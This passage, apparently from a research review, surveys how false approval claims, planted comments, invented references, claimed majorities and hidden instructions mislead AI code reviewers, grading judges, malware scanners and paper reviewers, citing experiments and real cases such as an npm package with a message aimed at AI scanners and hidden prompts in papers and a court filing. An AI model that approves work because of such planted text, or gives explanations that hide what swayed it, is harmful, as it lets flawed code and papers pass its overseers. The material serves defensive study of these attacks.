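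The researchers also used a stricter measure, which counts a flaw as found only if the model's explanation describes the recorded vulnerability. Two researchers independently compared the explanation for every flagged vulnerable file with the developers' fix. Under the neutral request, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation described something other than the recorded vulnerability in 71.0% of its detections. Even for Opus 4.5, the most accurate of the six models, the figure was 46.0%.

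The reassurance did much less damage by this measure. The share of flaws correctly identified fell by 3.6 to 27.9 percentage points across the four models in the March version, while detections fell by 16.2 to 93.5 points. Two models lost only 3.6 points, or nine of 247 files, which is small enough to be chance. The largest drop, about 69 files, is a serious effect.

The right measure depends on how a project uses the flags. If it blocks every flagged change, the detection rate is the relevant measure, because a flag stops a vulnerable file even when the explanation is wrong. But a project could not block 97% of its changes for long. If developers read the explanations and decide what to fix, a wrong explanation will probably waste their time and leave the flaw in place, so the number of correctly identified flaws matters more.

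The published figures allow a similar calculation for the two newer models. Of the vulnerable files that Sonnet 4.5 flagged, it explained 42.4% correctly under the neutral request and 58.5% after the reassurance. Multiplying these shares by its detection rates shows that it correctly identified about 41% of all the flaws under the neutral request and 44% after the reassurance. For Opus 4.5, the figures are about 52% and 55%. A rise of three points means little, especially since the name of the flaw type may have served as a hint. On balance, the false claim reduced the number of wrong explanations from these two models without reducing the number of correct ones.

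### Confirmation bias or deference?

The March version attributed the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence to fit one's expectations. The later version calls them a framing effect, in which the way information is presented changes a judgement although the content stays the same. Some cases fit either description well. For example, DeepSeek V3 found a missing safety step in one file under the neutral request but missed it when the researchers presented the file as secure, so the miss was evidently not due to a lack of ability.

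Confirmation bias doesn't explain other results well. A reviewer who expects a bug should report more bugs, but the weak hint of a security issue lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's detection rate from 68.4% to 43.7%. Shahriar and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-5.2, whose detection rate fell nine points below its neutral level when they told it that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable. The model seemed to react against the label.

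Deference to the person who sets the task may explain at least as much. The experiment put the reassurance in the reviewer's own prompt, along with its instructions. A model has some reason to believe its operator's description of the code, and a request to confirm something suggests which answer the operator would like. The experiment therefore shows how far a model trusts its operator. In principle, a model trusts an outside contributor's description less, but products that combine descriptions and instructions into one prompt may blur the difference.

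This kind of deference can do harm without an attacker, because teams write their own review prompts. Shahriar and colleagues also varied how their prompt described the consequences of a verdict. When it stressed the benefits of correctly recognising safe code, detection in C and C++ samples was on average 25 points lower than with a neutral prompt. Stressing the damage from a missed flaw left detection almost unchanged. A team tired of false alarms could easily add a sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code and miss many real flaws as a result.

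### False claims in actual descriptions

In the later version, Alexopoulos and colleagues moved the false claims into text that a contributor controls. They prepared 33 changes to 20 real projects, each of which undid an earlier security fix. The product that each project used, either Anthropic's Claude Code or the specialised review service CodeRabbit, then reviewed the changes. When the description only listed the changed files, the products rejected 29 of the 33. In 290 repeat reviews, they accepted a previously rejected change only 18 times.

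The researchers then added fixed claims to the descriptions, commit messages and code comments. Each claim was an appeal to an expert, an assertion that the code was correct or a false description of what the change did. The 264 tests covered every combination. Only one test led a product to approve a change it had rejected with the bare description, and the product rejected that change again in all five repeat reviews.

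Some of the claims backfired. In one review, Claude Code wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments." Claude Code accepted another change with a bare description, but rejected the same change when it was described as adding a protection that the code removed. However, more elaborate misleading descriptions got vulnerable changes past Copilot, Claude Code and CodeRabbit across the two versions of the study.

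Unlike the fixed claims, *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested a false record of prior approval separately. The researchers wrote code changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities and paired the same code with 15 kinds of description, one of which referred to an earlier review that had never happened. Eight review agents, each built on a different model, could search the project and inspect the change before approving or rejecting it. Their instructions did not mention security, so the agents had to raise any security concerns unprompted.

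A false claim of prior approval was among the most misleading descriptions for the weaker models, which rejected fewer than 35% of the changes that carried it. They rejected more than half when the description claimed that the change improved security. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 kept high rejection rates throughout, but GLM-5 did worse with the false approval than with any other description. When the changes it had accepted because of that claim were given a different description, it rejected over 80% of them.

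Melo and colleagues think the important difference is whether a model can check the claim. GPT-5.4-nano often noticed when a description mentioned new tests that were not in the change. It could not disprove a reference to a previous review this way, because any record of that review would have been somewhere the model could not look.

The benchmark makes the weaker models look worse than they would on ordinary malicious changes, because it keeps only changes that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano approved in a preliminary run and then includes both models in the results. It also contains no harmless changes, so it does not measure false alarms. Neither problem explains why the same model accepts identical code under one description and rejects it under another. That remains the best evidence that a false claim of approval in a pull request can affect the review.

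### Hiding the text from the reviewer

The most direct defence is metadata redaction, which removes the description and similar text before the model sees the change. A weaker variant leaves the text in place and tells the model to ignore it. The March version tested both.

Copilot had missed 12 vulnerable changes with misleading descriptions. When the researchers told it to disregard the title, description and commit messages and judge only the code, it caught all 12. For Claude Code, redaction alone restored detection in 11 of 16 cases, and redaction plus an explicit instruction restored it in 15.

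The later version separated the effects of different kinds of text. Removing the description alone restored detection in 16 of the 32 changes that had got past Claude Code or CodeRabbit. Removing the commit messages and code comments as well restored it in another 12. The remaining four were the ones the products had accepted even with a bare description. CodeRabbit had accepted three of those because of a bug in its system, and it rejected them consistently once the researchers emulated a fix. Full redaction therefore removed all the measurable effect of the misleading text.

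These tests started from changes that a reviewer had already missed, and a reviewer whose answers vary from run to run will catch a few of those on a second attempt even without a defence. When Alexopoulos and colleagues repeated the reviews without any redaction, Claude Code accepted the same changes again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. Asking again would therefore have reversed about a quarter of Claude Code's mistakes and a third of CodeRabbit's.

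When the researchers removed the description, Claude Code rejected 12 of 17 changes. CodeRabbit rejected only 4 of 15, which is no better than asking again, and it improved clearly only when the researchers also removed other text. Even without the description, misleading information in either the commit message or the code comments could still get one change through, and removing both was the only way to prevent this. A team that hides just the description may therefore get little protection, depending on the product.

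The perfect result for Copilot comes from only 12 cases, and a defence that worked 80% of the time would catch all 12 in about 7% of such experiments. A larger test gives more reason to doubt instructions alone. Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models misleading metadata and measured how often each one missed vulnerable samples that it had caught without the metadata. Warning the models that the text might come from whoever wrote the change cut this rate from 33% to 9% for GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the rate rose from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stayed between 39% and 88% for the five open models. An advantage of redaction is that it does not depend on the model following an instruction.

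### What a reviewer loses without the description

Neither version of the study tested redaction on honest changes, so the number of false alarms it adds is unknown. All 33 changes in the later version undid a security fix, so a reviewer was always right to be suspicious. In everyday work, a reviewer that doesn't see the explanation for a deleted check may raise a false alarm or spend extra time searching the project for an equivalent check.

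A reviewer also needs the description to judge whether a change does what its author intended. Suppose a developer wants to raise a discount from 5% to 10% and types 100% by mistake. The code may be secure, and the reviewer can catch the error only by reading the description. Redacting the description therefore suits a narrow security check much better than a general review.

Descriptions can also help expose an attacker. Several of the fixed claims failed because Claude Code noticed that the code contradicted the stated purpose of the change. In one project, it concluded that a change described as making the software more secure made it less secure. In the benchmark by Melo and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 called the submission deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews. If a system removes the description before the model reads the change, the model can't notice any lies the description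 contained.

A reasonable compromise would be to review each change twice. In the first review, the reviewer would see only the code, with comments removed, and list any security problems. In the second, the reviewer would read the description and check its claims against the code, the project's history and independent evidence, as Melo and colleagues recommend. The second review could add warnings, but could cancel one from the first only with proof from the project itself. For example, the reviewer would accept a developer's explanation that a check had moved after finding the check in its new place, but would ignore a claim that a colleague had approved the change unless there was a record of the approval that the change's author could not have written.

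This arrangement would cost more and still produce some unnecessary alarms, but it seems preferable to taking AI security review out of the automatic process. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that as an immediate measure for untrusted contributors because the review may create false confidence. However, the products rejected 29 of the 33 changes when nobody tried to mislead them. A project could keep those warnings without counting an AI reviewer's approval toward the approvals it requires.

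### Why the comment experiment came out differently

Thornton found no significant effect of false approval comments on any of eight models, but the March experiment found large effects on all four of its models. The experiments differ in where the claim appeared, which models they tested, what code the models read and how the researchers scored the answers.

Differences in scoring explain a large part of the contrast. Thornton's keyword scoring is closer to counting correctly identified flaws than to asking for a yes or no on a whole file, so its results are best compared with the fall of 3.6 to 27.9 points. Two of the four models are at the bottom of that range, and Thornton's experiment would probably have missed an effect of 3.6 points. By the same standard, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 showed no loss in either direction that would contradict Thornton's results.

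In Thornton's test, newer models did not consistently resist the reassurance better than older ones. Opus 4.5 resisted it better than any of the 2024 models, but Sonnet 4.5 lost more detections than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The detection rate of Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 2024 models, barely changed. But when Shahriar and colleagues told the same model in the prompt that an earlier analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable, its detection rate differed by 41 points between the two labels. They used other code and compared two opposite claims, which makes a large difference more likely. Still, their result shows that the model is not immune to claims in general.

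That suggests the claim's placement matters. A comment is part of the material under review, while the reassurance in the March experiment was part of the assignment. The 264 tests with fixed claims support this explanation, since the same team found almost no effect once it moved the claims into descriptions, commit messages and comments. But those tests also used whole review products that could search the project, so placement was not the only change. Melo and colleagues found that a false approval in a description can mislead weaker models, so keeping claims out of the prompt is not enough protection.

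The code probably mattered as well. The models' many wrong explanations suggest that they were often unsure in a file of 700 lines where the fix changed only five, so a claim could change their verdict more easily than in Thornton's short programs.

To measure the effect of placement alone, researchers would have to test the same false sentence separately in the prompt, a description and a comment, with the same model, files and scoring. They would also need harmless files and a neutral question that names the same type of flaw.

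## Fake authority and majority opinion in AI grading

Research on AI grading comes closer to such a controlled test, because the researchers often add a single sentence to an item and leave the rest unchanged. The AI reviewer, called a judge in this work, grades chatbot answers, exam answers or programs. Developers use its grades to compare models and to reward them in training, so a false claim that raises a grade may also affect what a later model learns.

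### How researchers measure a judge's bias

A judge works in one of two ways. In scoring, it reads a question and one answer and gives a mark or decides whether the answer is correct. In pairwise comparison, it reads a question and two answers and picks the better one.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built a test for twelve kinds of bias, mostly using comparisons. The judge compares two answers, the researchers add something that should not affect the result, and the judge compares them again. Two of the twelve concern approval. Authority bias is the tendency to favour an answer because an apparent authority supports it, and bandwagon bias is the tendency to favour one because most people supposedly do. The main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same:

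robustness rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ]

Here N is the number of items, yᵢ is the verdict on item i without the claim, and ŷᵢ is the verdict with it. The term 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ] is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they differ.

A judge may also change its verdict when it rereads the same text, so a low robustness rate can be partly due to chance. The consistency rate measures this by repeating the comparison without the claim. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) subtracts the robustness rate from the consistency rate to estimate the share of verdicts that the claim itself changed.

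In one of their examples, a claim changes 20 of 100 verdicts, and chance changes one verdict in ten. Chance then reverses 2 of those 20 changes and alters 8 of the other 80 verdicts. This leaves 18 + 8 = 26 changed verdicts, a robustness rate of 74%. The consistency rate is 90%, so the estimated effect is 90 − 74 = 16 points instead of the true 20. The estimate can therefore be too low, but on average it is not too high.

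The robustness rate also doesn't show in which direction a judge's verdicts shift. A judge that always turns against answers with a famous name attached will score as badly as one that always favours them.

### Comments that praise the code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that decide whether a program does what a task requires. It appeared in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The researchers took 200 beginner-level contest tasks in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), each with one correct and one incorrect solution by human programmers, for a total of 2,000 programs.

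The researchers removed all existing comments and then made six changes, one at a time, none of which affected what the program did. Four added a comment claiming that an expert had written and vouched for the code, that the code was correct, that a beginner had written it, or that it performed a somewhat different task. The other two were random variable names and an unused function.

The table shows how much each kind of comment raised or lowered a judge's accuracy, in percentage points. The figures are averages over the five languages and over correct and incorrect programs.

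| Judge | Expert author | Declared correct | Beginner author | Wrong task description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.7 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.1 | 24.7 | 1.5 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | 28.7 | 4.1 | 11.7 |

Random names changed accuracy by 4.3 points on average, and an unused function changed it by 3.1. GPT-4o's largest fall was 26.7 points. It accepted 86.5% of the correct Java programs when they had no comments, but only 59.8% when comments misdescribed the task. That is a serious weakness, but it made the judge reject good code, whereas a planted approval claim is meant to get work approved.

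The expert's endorsement had almost no effect, much as Thornton found for comments in security review. A short comment declaring the code correct had a much larger effect. It lowered GPT-4o's detection rate for incorrect Python programs from 63.1% to 51.0% and raised the share of correct programs the model accepted from 84.7% to 92.2%. This is the familiar trade-off between misses and false alarms. The comment raised Llama 3.1 70B's overall accuracy by about two points because the model had been rejecting about half of the correct programs, but a student who submits a broken program still benefits from adding it.

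A bare statement worked better than an expert's guarantee, which is odd because the expert comments also promised that the code was correct. Perhaps the short statement looked like a recorded result while the guarantee looked like boasting, but Moon and colleagues did not test this. In the examples they print, the judge reasoned soundly about the program under both kinds of comment but still reached the wrong verdict.

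The researchers conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust. The wrong descriptions affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 70B more than Llama 8B. But part of this difference arises because the smaller models had lower scores to begin with. Llama 8B initially accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs, so it could not lose more than 12 points there. When comments declared the code correct, the larger model in each pair did slightly better. These figures are therefore weak evidence that size makes judges worse.

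### Invented references and claimed majorities

Ye and colleagues tested both kinds of approval claim on pairs of chatbot answers, one of which was the preferred answer in an existing dataset. To test for authority bias, they added an invented book reference, web address or quotation from a famous person to an answer. To test for bandwagon bias, they told the judge that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people believed one answer was better.

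| Judge | Consistency rate | Robustness rate, invented reference | Robustness rate, claimed majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 71.0% |

Beyond the changes expected by chance, invented references changed about 1% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts and 24% of ChatGPT's, and claims of majority support changed between 13% and 31% of verdicts. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books or quotations on every judge. The size of the claimed majority hardly mattered, and Claude 3.5 was least robust when the claimed majority was only 60%.

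Lukassen and colleagues reran these tests in October 2026. They found that most of the references released with the original data seemed to belong to other questions, and that the better answer always came first. They generated new references, shuffled the order of the answers and made the claimed majority always support the worse answer.

In the rerun, claimed majorities changed 15% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond chance but only 1% to 6% of those of five language models from 2026. These lower rates are not clear evidence of progress, because the same version of GPT-4o that Ye and colleagues had tested also changed only 3% of its verdicts, down from about 13% in their figures. Differences in method must explain GPT-4o's drop. One possible reason is the placement of the majority claim, which Ye and colleagues describe adding to the judge's instructions and Lukassen and colleagues put after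 the two answers. In tests with pull requests, reassurance also had more effect when it was in the assignment than in the material under review. The rerun also used less randomness in GPT-4o's answers, which could explain some of the change.

Typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, are cheaper judges than language models but did worse. At the median, a 2026 language model costs 37 times as much per judgment. Claimed majorities clearly biased five of the eight typed models, changing 12% to 27% of their verdicts, and a claimed majority of 90% had more effect than one of 60% on all eight. Two of the five are built on Qwen3.8-27B, and they changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts, compared with 6% for Qwen3.8-27B itself. The researchers could not tell whether the extra training, the missing explanation or the form of the request caused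 the difference. Anyone who replaces a language-model judge with a cheaper version of the same model should test it for this bias again.

AI judges now tend to penalise answers that have invented references. The median 2026 language model picked the better answer 67% of the time when neither answer had a reference. This rose to 89% when the worse answer had an invented reference, and fell to 31% when the better answer had one. Penalising these references may be reasonable, since some were absurd. One credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest as the last step of a process. A test with real references would show whether the judges can tell them from invented ones.

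Results are mixed for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) told judges that a majority favoured the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one preference dataset fell from 73% to 37%. In its reasoning, the model often assessed the answers for itself, noted that the majority disagreed, and then changed its criteria to fit the majority's view.

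The figures suggest that reasoning helped somewhat on such datasets, although the researchers say it brought no improvement. Across four preference datasets, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller reasoning model based on Llama lost 21 and 28 points on average, while the closest models without reasoning lost 33 and 37. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares models with their thinking mode on and off, and reports that thinking made them more robust to every bias tested, including the bandwagon effect. Reasoning probably helps, but the choice of model can matter more, since GPT-4o does not reason in this way and lost only 7 points on those four datasets.

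### Does a checkable answer protect the judge?

False claims seem likely to affect a judge less when it can work out the answer, as with a chemistry problem, than when it has to predict which of two poems people will prefer. Wang and colleagues found this difference for false claims about what the majority believes. The five models they tested lost an average of 25 points on preference datasets, but only 2 on factual questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology.

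The pattern reversed for authority claims. False expert support for wrong answers lowered accuracy on the factual questions by about 15 points, while accuracy on the preference datasets rose by 2. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), which compares endorsements from four levels of expertise, also reports authority bias in scientific, legal and medical tasks with fixed answers. The code judges in the study by Moon and colleagues also had a checkable task, and a short false comment lowered their detection rates.

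The reversal may have a sensible basis. A majority's opinion is relevant to a question of taste, since the question is partly about what people like, but it is weak evidence about a chemical reaction, where an expert's opinion is relevant. The models may have learned which kind of support usually goes with which kind of question, a pattern that attackers can exploit with false claims.

The exact figures deserve some caution. The factual questions were multiple-choice with ten options, so the task was closer to answering exam questions than to grading answers. Without any claim, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76% on chemistry in the majority experiment and 91% in the authority experiment, so differences of a few points for a single model mean little. Each of the two reasoning models also has identical history and psychology results in the majority experiment, which looks like a copying error.

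Ye and colleagues found that biases generally affected preference data more than factual data, but this does not settle the question either, because they tested authority and majority claims only on the preference data. Also, both answers in their factual dataset were meant to be correct and differed only in how clearly they were written, so a judge could not have chosen between them by solving the problem.

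A judge's confidence probably matters more than whether the task has a right answer. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. In mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 answered 94% of the questions correctly and lost 3 points to false authority, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 60% correctly and lost 27. A checkable answer seems to help a judge that can check it. But references attached to the better answer changed even confident verdicts, so confidence does not always protect a judge.

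### What reduces the effect

The simplest remedy is to hide the claim. These experiments already measure its effect, because hiding the claim would return each judge to its accuracy without it. Wang and colleagues also tested three remedies that leave the claim in place: a prompt warning the judge not to follow crowds or trust experts without checking, an instruction to look for bias in its own reasoning, and a set of five worked examples. The table gives average accuracy for the five models.

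| False claim and task | Claim present | With warning | With self-check | With examples | Claim hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, preferences | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% | 64% |
| Majority, chemistry | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% | 50% |
| Authority, preferences | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% | 65% |
| Authority, chemistry | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% | 55% |

The worked examples look best on preferences, but they raised accuracy well above what the judges achieved with no claim. That gain may not reflect better judgment, because the expert and the majority are both wrong in the examples printed in the paper, and the test claims also always supported the wrong answer. With only two answers to choose from, a judge could get full marks by picking the one without support. Llama 3.3's chemistry scores are another reason for doubt, since it answered 81% of the questions correctly with the examples and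 only 35% when no claim was present. A fair test would include true claims, to show whether the remedy makes a judge reject good advice.

The self-check has a smaller effect but doesn't require knowing which bias to expect. On chemistry, it worked as well as hiding the authority claim. The warning did not help with the majority claims on chemistry, perhaps because those claims had not lowered average accuracy.

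A claim must be found before it can be hidden from the grader. Finding it is easy when it is in a separate field and harder when it is part of the answer. Ye and colleagues asked two models to identify the bias in judging prompts. Both recognised 84% of the invented references, while GPT-4-Turbo recognised all the majority claims and Claude 3.5 recognised 92% of them.

Ye and colleagues also told judges to solve the question themselves before comparing the answers. Accuracy rose by 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and by 7% for GLM-4. But these comparisons contained no planted claims, so the gains don't show that solving first protects judges from deception.

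Moon and colleagues tested a similar defense against false comments. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote test cases for each task and then used them to judge the Python programs. The comment declaring the code correct lowered the model's detection rate for incorrect programs by 6.7 points with the test cases, compared with 11.7 points without them. However, using the test cases also lowered accuracy on programs without comments from about 72% to 67%. The model only reasoned about what each program would do with the test cases, and running the programs would be a better check.

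Reading a judge's explanations is not a dependable safeguard. Ye and colleagues found judges whose explanations gave an invented reference as a reason for their choice. But *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and a Gemini model favoured answers labelled as the work of an expert, and that none of their explanations mentioned any label. The models instead justified their choices by the clarity or completeness of the answer.

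### When a judge should defer

A judge that ignored all authority would make avoidable mistakes. An examiner's answer key, for example, is an authority claim. If the task is to predict which of two slogans the public will like, a genuine poll is better evidence than the judge's own opinion.

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, a real expert does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the expert is right are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.7/0.3), or about 3.9 to 1, so the judge should defer, provided the expert's opinion is not forged.

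Suppose that a share f of the endorsements are fake and always support the worse answer. An endorsement then supports the better answer with probability 0.9 × (1 − f). The judge should prefer the endorsement to its own verdict only if that probability is above 0.7, which requires f below about 22%. If more than about 44% are fake, an endorsement is wrong more often than right, and the judge should count it against the answer it supports.

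A judge can't learn f by reading an answer, but the people who set up the judge can keep f close to zero by supplying the expert's opinion themselves, through a channel that the answer's author can't write to.

Deference also makes more sense when the judge can check less. A judge that can run a program against reliable tests has little reason to consider who praised it. But if the answer depends on a patient's examination or a company's private records, the best evidence available may be a claim from someone who has seen them. The judge should then report that its verdict depends on that claim, so that whoever uses the grade can check the claim with its source.

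## Messages to AI readers hidden in malware, research papers and court filings

In the grading experiments, researchers wrote the false claims themselves and could measure their effect. People with something to gain have also planted messages for AI readers in malicious software, research papers and court filings. In most of these cases, nobody knows whether an AI model read the message or treated it as true. Many of the messages are orders or mix orders with claims, so they only partly fit the definition of a planted approval claim.

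### A false assurance in an npm package

npm is the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages of ready-made code. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported that a package called eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 contained a message apparently meant for AI security scanners. The name imitates eslint-plugin-unicorn, a popular add-on for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes. According to Koi Security, the company that found the message, the publisher had copied the real add-on's description but included none of its checks. When a programmer installed the package, a script ran automatically, collected the computer's environment variables and sent them to the attacker. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they run, and they often include passwords and access keys.

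The message is a line of text stored in a variable that the rest of the program never uses. It begins with an order to the reader to forget what it knows, followed by a planted approval claim that the code is legitimate and has been tested in an internal sandbox, an isolated environment for trying out software.

Koi Security says it does not know whether the message fooled a scanner, and there is no evidence that it did. The download count doesn't show whether it worked, because a programmer can install a package from npm without an AI reviewer checking it first. Koi Security reported nearly 17,000 downloads and The Hacker News reported 18,988, but such counts usually include automated downloads, so the number of victims was probably smaller.

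The package stayed on npm for almost two years, even though Package Analysis, an automated project of the Open Source Security Foundation, identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024. npm did not remove it, and the publisher kept releasing new versions. Vulnerability databases listed only version 1.1.6, so programmers who installed version 1.2.1 got no warning, although it stole the same data. A new version number was enough to avoid a warning, whether or not the message had any effect.

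The only documented effect of the message was to get the package flagged by Koi Security's scanner, which the company had trained to look for text that tries to manipulate AI tools. Koi sells this scanner, so it has a reason to present the threat as new and serious. Still, a similar message might work against a weaker scanner, as Cloudflare's test notices did against some cheaper models.

### Malware that aims for a refusal

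In June 2026, attackers spreading Shai-Hulud, a worm that moves through npm packages, began one infected file with a long passage resembling material that AI companies' safety filters block. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), a report for the software security company JFrog, explains that the malware could get through without a clean verdict if the filter stopped the model from answering and the scanning system treated a missing answer as a sign that the file was safe.

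This text works even without persuading the model, because it can trigger safety filters, often called guardrails, that are separate from the model. They check the model's input and output, and can replace an answer with a refusal. When Cohen gave the file to several models, Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every set-up. Gemini's blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the models had already noted the suspicious code in partial answers that appeared before the refusal, so they could recognise the malware. Cohen tested only one file in a handful of set-ups, and the results will change as companies adjust their filters.

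A scanning system needs a third outcome besides "clean" and "malicious", so that a refusal sends the file to static analysis, a test run in isolation or a person. Cohen lists several warning signs that could be detected without AI, including that the package ran a script on installation although it supposedly contained only type definitions. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, likewise quotes an analysis according to which rule-based detection still works on such files.

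A security team can count a scanner's refusals and investigate them. When a scanner accepts a false approval claim, it returns a clean verdict that looks exactly like a correct one, so the attack is much harder to notice afterwards.

### Hidden requests for praise in research papers

Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences give the job to a chatbot, often against the rules. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had exploited this by hiding instructions in papers on the preprint server arXiv, in white or tiny text that people would not notice. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for similar wording and found 18 such papers.

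Ten of the 18 contained only an instruction to write a positive review. Three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, with reasons such as the paper's novelty, and two combined both approaches. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, listing major strengths and trivial weaknesses. None included a claim that an earlier reviewer had approved the paper, so they are closer to prompt injection than to planted approval claims. Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers, but the true number is probably higher because authors could hide the text in the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

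Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI illicitly. Lin replies that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by telling the AI to review a completely different paper. All the hidden instructions in the sample favoured the authors. Many were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought.

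#### How much the hidden text helps

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested whether such text works. Keuper randomly selected 1,000 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), told ten models that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers, and had them write reviews in its format. Each model reviewed the papers with no added text, with a short passage that called the paper good and asked for high scores, and with a matching passage that called it bad and asked for low scores.

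The table shows the share of reviews with a positive rating, meaning "borderline accept" or higher. The share was 43% among the original human reviews. The last column shows the share of outputs with an invalid rating, such as a 4, which is not on the conference's scale.

| Model | No added text | Favourable text | Unfavourable text | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
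| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |

Adding a sentence or two of unfavourable text made five models go from accepting most papers to accepting none. Favourable text, which is what authors want, had much less room to help because six of the ten models already accepted at least 85% of the papers without it. Only GPT-5-mini, which had been close to the human acceptance rate, changed dramatically. However, acceptance rates hide some of the benefit because they count borderline and enthusiastic acceptances alike. *Are We There Yet?* (2024), an earlier experiment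 that Lin cites, found that injected text could raise average scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

The three models that hardly reacted may not have been more resistant, since they also gave invalid ratings more than half the time. Keuper suggests that a model that follows instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. The added text combined an opinion with an order, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. In the main test, Keuper placed the text directly before the paper in the prompt instead of hiding it in the file. A separate test showed that hidden text reaches the prompt when software extracts the characters stored in a PDF, but not when it reads an image of the page.

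#### Conferences set traps of their own

ICLR responded with a rule for its 2026 conference that treats hidden text as collusion between author and reviewer if it leads to a positive AI-written review. According to Lin, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began giving every submission an official AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. An official system can at least screen papers for hidden text before the model reads them.

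The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) themselves hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, telling any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer would be extremely unlikely to use both by chance. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person also checked each flagged review in case the reviewer was reporting the hidden text.

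They applied the results only to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and flagged 795 reviews by 506 of them, or about 1% of all reviews. They also rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers, who were reviewing in return for their own submissions, had broken the rule.

The evidence that hidden text affects real reviews is stronger from the trap than from the arXiv papers. In hundreds of cases, an AI model followed a hidden instruction and the reviewer submitted the result. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The true number of AI-written reviews was probably higher, because a reviewer could avoid detection just by editing the text. But the instruction was to include two harmless phrases, not to give a favourable verdict, so this does not prove that the models would have praised a bad paper on request.

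### Hidden instructions in a court filing

In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer tried the same method on the Connecticut Superior Court, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Elliott had asked the court to rule against the defendant by default, and the clerk had refused. On 24 July, Elliott filed a new motion that used tiny white text on a white background to instruct any AI model to agree with the filing and help reverse the clerk's decision. The text described the reversal as a ruling already due in Elliott's favour. A second filing that day contained a shorter version. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports downloading the documents from the court's website and finding the text in them.

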